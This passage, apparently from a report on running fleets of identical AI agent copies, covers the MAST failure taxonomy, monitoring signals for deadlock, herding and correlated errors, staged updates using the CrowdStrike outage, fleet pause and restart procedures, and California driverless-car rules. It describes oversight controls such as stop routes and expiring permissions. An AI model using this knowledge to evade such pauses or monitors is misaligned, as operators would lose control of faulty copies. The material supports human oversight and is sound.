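An operator does not need to read every log. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every category and about 81% of the detailed types, but finding 99% of the types took 2,000 runs. Random samples work less well for failures between copies, which may be visible only across logs from the same few minutes. For those failures, it is better to read all the logs from one incident.

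### What MAST covers

The best-known catalogue of such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They built it by closely analysing 150 traces (records of complete runs) with expert annotators, then had a language model label a full set of 1,642 traces from seven popular agent frameworks. Human annotators agreed with one another at κ = 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the language model agreed with the human annotators at κ = 0.77.

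MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. Flaws in the system's design, such as repeated steps or agents that don't stop when they should, account for about 44% of the labelled failures. Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input, accounts for 32%. The remaining 24% involve stopping too early or checking the work badly. Meiklejohn reports that the frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and that adding a check against the overall goal raised success by 15.6%.

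These labels describe symptoms and don't always explain the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to its own agents and compared failed runs with successful ones. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition was a poor clue. Incorrect checking was a much better clue, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

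MAST applies only partly to fleets of identical copies. Most of its traces come from small teams whose members have different roles and work on one task together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those systems shared a coordinator and a workspace, and that some of MAST's failure modes don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. The 14 modes don't include deadlock, contention, herding or correlated error. A hundred copies could all choose the same overloaded server without any of their traces showing a MAST failure. MAST is useful for checking how individual copies work and hand over results, but the operator needs other measures for the fleet as a whole.

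### Signals to watch in service

| Signal | What it reveals | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent waiting | Contention, or deadlock if the same copies wait all the time | Find out what they are waiting for and start fewer copies |
| Age of the oldest locks | A dead or stuck holder, or a circle of waiting copies | Check that the holder is working, then look for a loop |
| Duplicated work | Failed claims, or no record of finished tasks | Stop issuing the affected tasks and repair the record |
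| Concentration of choices in each round | Herding | Let the harness assign or draw the choices |
| Retry rate | Overload that may sustain itself | Cap retries across the whole fleet |
| Backlog of help requests | A common shock, or too few helpers | Hold back new work and first answer requests that unblock other copies |
| The same error in many copies at once | A shared blind spot, changed input or faulty update | Stop that type of task and reverse the latest change |

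If five copies out of 100 are deadlocked, the average share of time spent waiting rises by only about five percentage points, which is easy to miss, so the operator should also look at the copies that have waited longest. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing current readings with those from the initial deployment, which makes a slow decline easier to see. A sudden rise in one kind of help request can warn the operator before a backlog forms. Waymo now watches for this in requests about dark traffic lights.

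The alarm for simultaneous errors needs a threshold. Suppose 100 copies each finish one task a minute and get 2% wrong, for an average of two errors a minute. If the errors are independent, an alarm set at eight errors in a minute would go off by chance about every 17 hours, and one set at ten about every three weeks. Copies of one model make correlated errors even on a normal day, so the operator should adjust the threshold to the fleet's own record.

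This alarm also needs something outside the fleet that can recognise an error, such as a person or an independent test that checks a small daily sample.

### Releasing updates in stages

An operator who updates every copy at once creates a common shock. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its security software on Windows computers around the world. The file used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, so the program read memory outside the valid range and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand.

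Customers could delay new versions of the CrowdStrike program, but configuration files of this kind went to everyone. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages too. No language model was involved, but a new prompt or tool description can reach every copy of an agent just as quickly and may look just as minor.

In a staged release, the new version might go to 1% of the copies, then 10%, then 50%, then all, with a check before each step. This keeps known faults in service longer. Suppose 1,000 copies each do 30 tasks a day, and the current version spoils 2% of them, or 600 a day. If the update that fixes the fault spends a day at each of the three partial stages, the old version spoils another 594 + 540 + 300 = 1,434 tasks.

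Now suppose a bad update would stop every copy that received it for a day. Releasing it to all the copies at once would lose 30,000 tasks, but a first stage of 1% would limit the loss to 300. On these figures, the slow release saves more tasks than it loses if more than about one update in 20 is that bad. With stages of an hour instead of a day, the delay loses only about 60 tasks, and the threshold falls to about one update in 500. An urgent fix is therefore a reason to shorten the stages rather than skip them. An hour would have been enough to expose the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed computers almost immediately.

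Short stages miss rarer faults. By the rule of three, ten copies that complete 300 tasks in a day will probably reveal a fault that affects 1% of tasks, but not one that affects 0.1%. Herding may not appear until most copies run the new version.

Running two versions together can also cause failures. If the old version locks the database before the server and the new version locks them in the opposite order, the two can deadlock with each other, even though a fleet running only one version would not. The operator should test the mixture before release. The operator should also be able to restore the old version from outside the copy, because a copy that crashes on startup can't download its own repair.

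### Pausing and restarting

Pausing a fleet should require less authority than restarting it. Anyone on duty should be able to order a pause, because a fault can spread while staff look for a manager. A named person should approve a restart only after checking that the cause is gone. The harness can also pause the fleet automatically when several signals indicate a fault, though a false alarm then stops all the work.

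A pause can cover one activity, place or software version. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them, although the order covered only California. City rides continued. The wider pause makes sense because the cars are copies, so one in Phoenix may have the same weakness as one in San Francisco. The California restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

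To pause a fleet, the harness should first stop issuing tasks. Each copy should then finish or undo its current change, save its work, release its locks and report that it has stopped. Freezing every copy immediately would leave locks in place and changes half made. After a time limit, the harness should end any copy that has not reported and cancel its permission to write, so that a late change fails. A robot or car also needs somewhere to stop that doesn't block the others.

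The stop command needs its own route to the copies, because the service they normally use may be the one that has failed. Another option is to give each copy a permission to act that expires unless the harness renews it every few minutes. A copy that loses contact then stops by itself, but a fault in the renewal service stops the whole fleet.

Restarting all the copies at once can recreate the overload. Suppose 1,000 copies each send 20 requests while reloading their files, and the shared service can handle 2,000 requests a minute. If they all start together, they send 20,000 requests, many of which will time out, and the copies will retry them. Starting 80 copies a minute uses 80% of the capacity and takes about 13 minutes. Each copy should also reread the current state of its task before acting, since people or other programs may have changed it during the pause.

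Work piles up while a fleet is paused. If 100 tasks arrive per minute, a two-hour pause leaves 12,000 waiting. A fleet that can finish 120 a minute then needs ten hours to clear the backlog, because new tasks keep arriving. Deleting tasks that nobody needs any more helps. Moving physical agents also takes care. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo returned its parked cars to the depots in stages. Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* says this was meant to avoid adding to congestion or hindering emergency crews.

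### Rules for whole fleets

Reid and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that principles for governing systems of several language-model agents were emerging but that there were no established standards. Driverless cars have more specific rules. The California DMV announced a set on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some took effect at once, and the state is phasing in others.

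Several of these rules apply to the whole fleet, not just to each car. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and the company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave. The company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, so it needs enough staff for times when many crews call at once. It must also report vehicle immobilisations, which could show whether many cars get stuck together. If public safety requires it, the DMV can limit the number of cars and where, how fast and in what weather they drive.

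Other California measures deal less directly with fleets. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Senate Bill 1246, signed on 30 September, sets further emergency response requirements for driverless-car companies. The state's Public Utilities Commission issued a proposed decision on 4 September, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating conditions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but it does not cover failures of many cars at once.

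California's testing requirement is also based on miles driven, not on how many cars are on the road together. A company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars. Mileage alone can't reveal shortages of remote help, because ten cars that each drive 140 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in about five weeks without ever competing with 800 others for a helper. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles and their operation are safe, and a company could use it to address such shortages.
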